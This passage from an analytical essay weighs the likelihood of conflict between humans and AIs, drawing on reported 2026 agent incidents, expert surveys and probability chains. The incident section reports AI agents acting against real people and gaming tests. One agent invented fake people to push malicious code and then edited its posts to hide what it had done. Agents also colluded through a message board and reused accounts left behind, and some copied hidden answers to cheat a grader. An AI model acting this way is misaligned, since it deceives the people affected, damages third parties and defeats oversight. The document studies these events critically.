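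The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but then concluded that the scene was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. A newer research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and warns that six runs are too few to show that newer models behave better.

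The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people and organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500. The rate depends heavily on the task and the setting, so neither number is a general rate of misbehaviour.

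In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left messages offering to help others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This kind of cooperation is therefore not limited to OpenAI's research model. AISI thinks a mistake in some of the instructions, which made the task look impossible, contributed to the behaviour, but agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is not sure how far the agents understood that the people were real.

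### How the incidents bear on the conflict claim

The incidents confirm a narrow form of the claim's first part, that goals conflict. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. But the agents were trying to do well on a test that people had given them, and the conflict was over the means they used. Training had encouraged such behavior. For example, the training system rewarded one agent that had copied a hidden answer instead of working it out. These agents were quite different from an AI that wants the world's land and energy for its own purposes.

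There is also no sign that the agents were hostile to humanity. They seem to have been indifferent to Hugging Face, which happened to store data that might help them. This fits the view that the danger from AI comes from indifference, and shows that an indifferent AI can do real damage long before it becomes superintelligent.

The attack was also based on a mistake, because the grader that the agents wanted to fool didn't exist. They were wrong about whether there was anything to gain, whereas the mistakes in the bargaining model are about who would win. OpenAI could have removed the agents' main reason for the attack by telling them how it scored the test, but this would also have told them how to cheat.

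The evidence clearly weighs against the second part, comparable power. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face shut them out by cancelling their access. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that nearly all work with this family of models had been shut down. However, METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. If large numbers can partly make up for limited ability, AIs could become dangerous opponents earlier than tests of single models suggest. OpenAI also discovered the attack only a week after it ended, a delay that would matter much more with AIs that could keep themselves running on other people's computers.

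The incidents provide little evidence about the third part, whether the two sides would fight instead of settling. Nobody offered the agents a deal, and the humans didn't know there was anyone to negotiate with. As far as METR could see, the agents that lost access to Hugging Face did not retaliate. We don't know what they would have done with more at stake. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have been willing to do worse under different circumstances, which this one did not cover.

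These events are perhaps the best evidence so far about what happens by default, because all three organizations were taking the precautions they then considered normal. Those precautions failed to prevent theft and deception, but ordinary caution limited the damage, as when the maintainer refused the code. AISI adds that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

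### Plans to restrain AIs

Since July, "without deliberate planning" has no longer been a good description of the world.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and models derived from it. In August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its other training. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites.

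Companies and governments also began to plan together. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence.

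Most of this counts as planning in the sense that the claim requires, since it goes beyond existing law and ordinary product testing, but it is weak. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory can still gain by moving faster than its rivals. Talks between Washington and Beijing may do more to prevent a war between states over AI than to prevent a war with AIs.

The new plans also make it harder to test the claim that violent conflict is likely. If no war comes, supporters of the claim can credit the planning, and critics can answer that there would have been no war anyway. The months before July 2026 may be the closest we will get to a record of what happens without such plans, but AIs were then too weak to fight a war.

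### Plans that give AIs a reason to cooperate

Nearly all these measures are meant to make it harder for AIs to do harm. OpenAI's plan after the attack consists of stronger security, closer monitoring, faster response to incidents, and better training. The first three restrain the models, and the fourth is meant to change their goals. None of them offers models anything in return for good behaviour, whereas rights to own property and make contracts would.

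In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. In an experiment earlier that year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic told a Claude model that it could object to a kind of training it disliked, and offered to spend small sums of money on causes it chose. The model was free to refuse the offer. It sometimes accepted and objected openly instead of pretending to comply.

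Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma shows why restraint and promises might work better together.

- **Restraint alone.** Suppose better security cuts the AI's chance of a successful attack on peaceful humans to one half. That attack is now worth 2500 instead of 5000, which is less than the 3000 from peace. But an AI that expects humans to attack will still fight, because fighting back is worth 1000 and giving in is worth nothing.
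- **A promise alone.** Suppose the AI believes that people will store it after a shutdown and run it again one day, and it values this at 1200. It now prefers giving in to fighting back, but it would still gain by attacking peaceful humans.
- **Both.** Peace is the AI's best choice whatever humans do.

Anthropic's promise is much weaker than the one in this example. It commits the company to storing models but not to running them again, and an AI that wants to achieve something in the world gains little from being stored. A promise also deters an attack only if the attacker would lose what it was promised. OpenAI encrypted the research model that led the attack and locked it away, which is roughly what Anthropic promises to models that have done nothing wrong. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the model, such as further investigation. But if companies store every model however it behaves,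 storage gives models no reason to behave well.

Simpler measures might have helped more in July. Of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board, 93% were among the 22% of tasks that no model has ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. An agent with an impossible task could only fail or cheat. If OpenAI had given credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, many agents would have had less reason to look for a way around it. Some might then have given up on tasks that were merely hard, so somebody would have had to check their reports. An easy way to contact a human would have removed one of the reasons agents gave for staying silent, and OpenAI would have learned whether any of them would use it.

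## Expert surveys and probability estimates

After the July attack, several people who work on AI safety warned publicly about AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

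Neither of them was predicting a war. Surveys of larger groups also nearly always ask about extinction or loss of control rather than war, and a person's answer can differ greatly from their view on war. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 30%, all of it from a surprise pathogen, and give war no chance. Someone else could put extinction at 2% but expect a war that humans would probably win, and only this second person could accept the claim that violent conflict is the likely outcome.

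### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it invited people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 but did not publish the answers until September 2026. The figures for the 2024 survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

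| | October 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the extinction question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who answered at least 10%, over three wordings | About 47% | 51% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. In the later survey, about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that another quarter put it at 1% or less, and concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to rely on.

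The median doubled in fourteen months, but the share of respondents who answered at least 10% rose by only about four percentage points and the mean by two. Respondents tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom anything in between, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds.

The wording of a question also changed the answers. AI Impacts asked some of the 2023 respondents how likely it was that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. That is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the probability should be lower. But 51% of this group answered at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who got the broader question. A third question asked everyone to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was only 9%, although it should include every case of extinction.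 Partition dependence would explain this, because the worst outcome was one of five listed.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the extinction question. These differences support the criticism, but they don't eliminate the concern. Even on the five-way question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

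Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, and some of the researchers' other answers are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of doing so for every occupation only by 2098. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times had reported that AIs were already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

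Who chooses to respond to a survey may matter as much as how well they forecast. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard, using a slightly changed version of the extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. AI Impacts tried to avoid this kind of self-selection by paying participants and revealing little about the topic in its invitations. Only about 10% of its 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so most were probably not campaigners. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field.

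### What forecasting panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) puts the same questions to AI experts and to "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In its 2022 tournament, 169 participants discussed their predictions in several stages. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers another study, of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

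The most recent figures from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The overall medians below come from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg column.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
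|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median superforecaster, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

We can't read these numbers as an update of the 2022 ones, because one set is about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and the other is about extinction, which is much less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, after readers noticed that it had reported a question about what other people would conclude as if it were an ordinary forecast.

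Superforecasters give more consistent probabilities than AI researchers, but they earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within a few years. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so we don't know which group to trust on this subject.

The panel's question is more useful than one about extinction for assessing whether violent conflict is the likely outcome, because it puts an upper limit on the experts' estimates for a large war. A war between humans and AIs that killed a tenth of humanity within five years would be one kind of AI-related catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than such a catastrophe overall. If the experts were consistent, their median for such a war this century would be at most 5%, or 10% if AI progress is rapid.

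This upper limit does not cover smaller wars, including any on the scale of the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population. The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Any serious war would meet that threshold, but so would many accidents. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

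The ceiling also depends on what people do to prevent a catastrophe. Forecasters took into account the precautions they expected, and some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a large one. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The conflict claim, however, is about a world without deliberate planning. If someone thinks war is 50% likely without planning and impossible with it, and sees a 20% chance that people fail to plan, their overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. A low forecast may therefore come from confidence in human precautions rather than in AIs.

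In a recent study reported in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10% if nobody introduces more safeguards. The study defines catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster would count.

### Whether anyone has asked about war

The same FRI panel comes closest to addressing how a catastrophe would happen. In their written explanations, participants mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and an AI turning against humanity. Even the last of these need not involve a long war. FRI did not report separate probabilities for these routes. One participant thought the most plausible paths to so many deaths would involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role.

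In other surveys that ask experts what worries them most, war between humans and machines is not among the leading answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently the study that NDTV describes, 272 experts each chose three concerns for the years to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralization of power with 24%. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and most often heard concerns about the concentration of power and about AI progress speeding up out of public view. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says that most of the 103 researchers polled in October 2026 saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

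People can worry about an outcome because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these rankings can't be read as probabilities. They do suggest that experts find it easier to imagine humans misusing AI than a war between humans and AI.

Some of AI Impacts' other questions bear indirectly on parts of the conflict claim. On the first part, conflicting goals, AI Impacts asked in its 2023 survey how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less than 50% likely. However, 54% of respondents to another question thought that AIs doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what people want, was at least a very important problem.

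Survey respondents also estimated how long AI would take to go from doing every task better and more cheaply than humans to being vastly better at every profession. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. These answers suggest that humans and AI would have comparable power for longer than people who expect a sudden takeover believe. But an AI could be stronger than humanity in a war without being vastly better at every profession, and the answers are three years old.

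### Multiplying the parts

Another way to estimate an unfamiliar risk is to split it into steps and multiply their probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first circulated in 2021. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's original probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AIs that plan strategically and have powerful abilities | 65% |
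| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building such AIs so that they don't seek power against people's wishes is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AIs seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This goes so far that humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

None of the steps in Carlsmith's argument requires a war, and multiplying their probabilities gives about 5%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that he eventually raised his estimate to more than 10%, and that reviewers who used the same steps arrived at different probabilities.

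We can apply the same method to the first three parts of the conflict claim. The numbers below are not estimates, and no survey supports them. They all describe a world without deliberate planning, so the fourth part doesn't need a separate number.

| | Goals conflict | Power is comparable for a time | The two sides fail to settle | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low values | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% |
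| Low, but goals conflict more often | **0.8** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Low, but power is comparable more often | 0.5 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 11% |
| Low, but settlements fail more often | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.6** | 12% |
| High values | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 34% |

Within these ranges, the chance of war depends most on whether the two sides would settle. Moving that estimate from its low to its high value doubles the chance of war, while the changes to the other two estimates multiply it by 1.6 and 1.75. None of the surveys above included a question about whether the two sides would settle.

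Someone with other ranges might reach a different conclusion. A person who expects one AI to overtake humanity within days might put the chance of comparable power at 5%, and the product then can't exceed 5%, whatever the other two numbers are. More generally, the chance of war along this path can't be higher than the smallest of the three numbers. Anyone who thinks even one part is less likely than not needs some other path to war to defend the claim that violent conflict is the likely outcome.

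The most common objection to such calculations is that they leave out other paths to war. For example, humans and AIs might fight because they wrongly believe that their goals conflict. With the low values, the probability that their goals are compatible is 0.5. If power is still comparable with probability 0.4, and a mistake then leads to war with probability 0.1, this path adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The total rises from 6% to 8%, an increase of a third. With the high values, the same kind of mistake adds only 1.4 percentage points to a total of 34%. Leaving out a path is therefore a bigger problem when a chain of probabilities is used to argue that war is very unlikely.

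Long chains can also produce low estimates through caution alone. Suppose someone is almost sure of every step but cautiously gives each one only 93%. Multiplying these gives 80% for three steps and 48% for ten, even if the longer chain only describes the same events in more detail. Carlsmith's six steps could have this problem, although his lowest values were 40%, well below near-certainty.

The parts of the conflict claim also affect one another. If AIs grow stronger quickly, there is less time for a war, but humans have more reason to start one. A high chance that the two sides have comparable power may therefore go with a low chance that they fail to reach a settlement, and someone who picks the highest plausible value for each part will overstate the chance of war.
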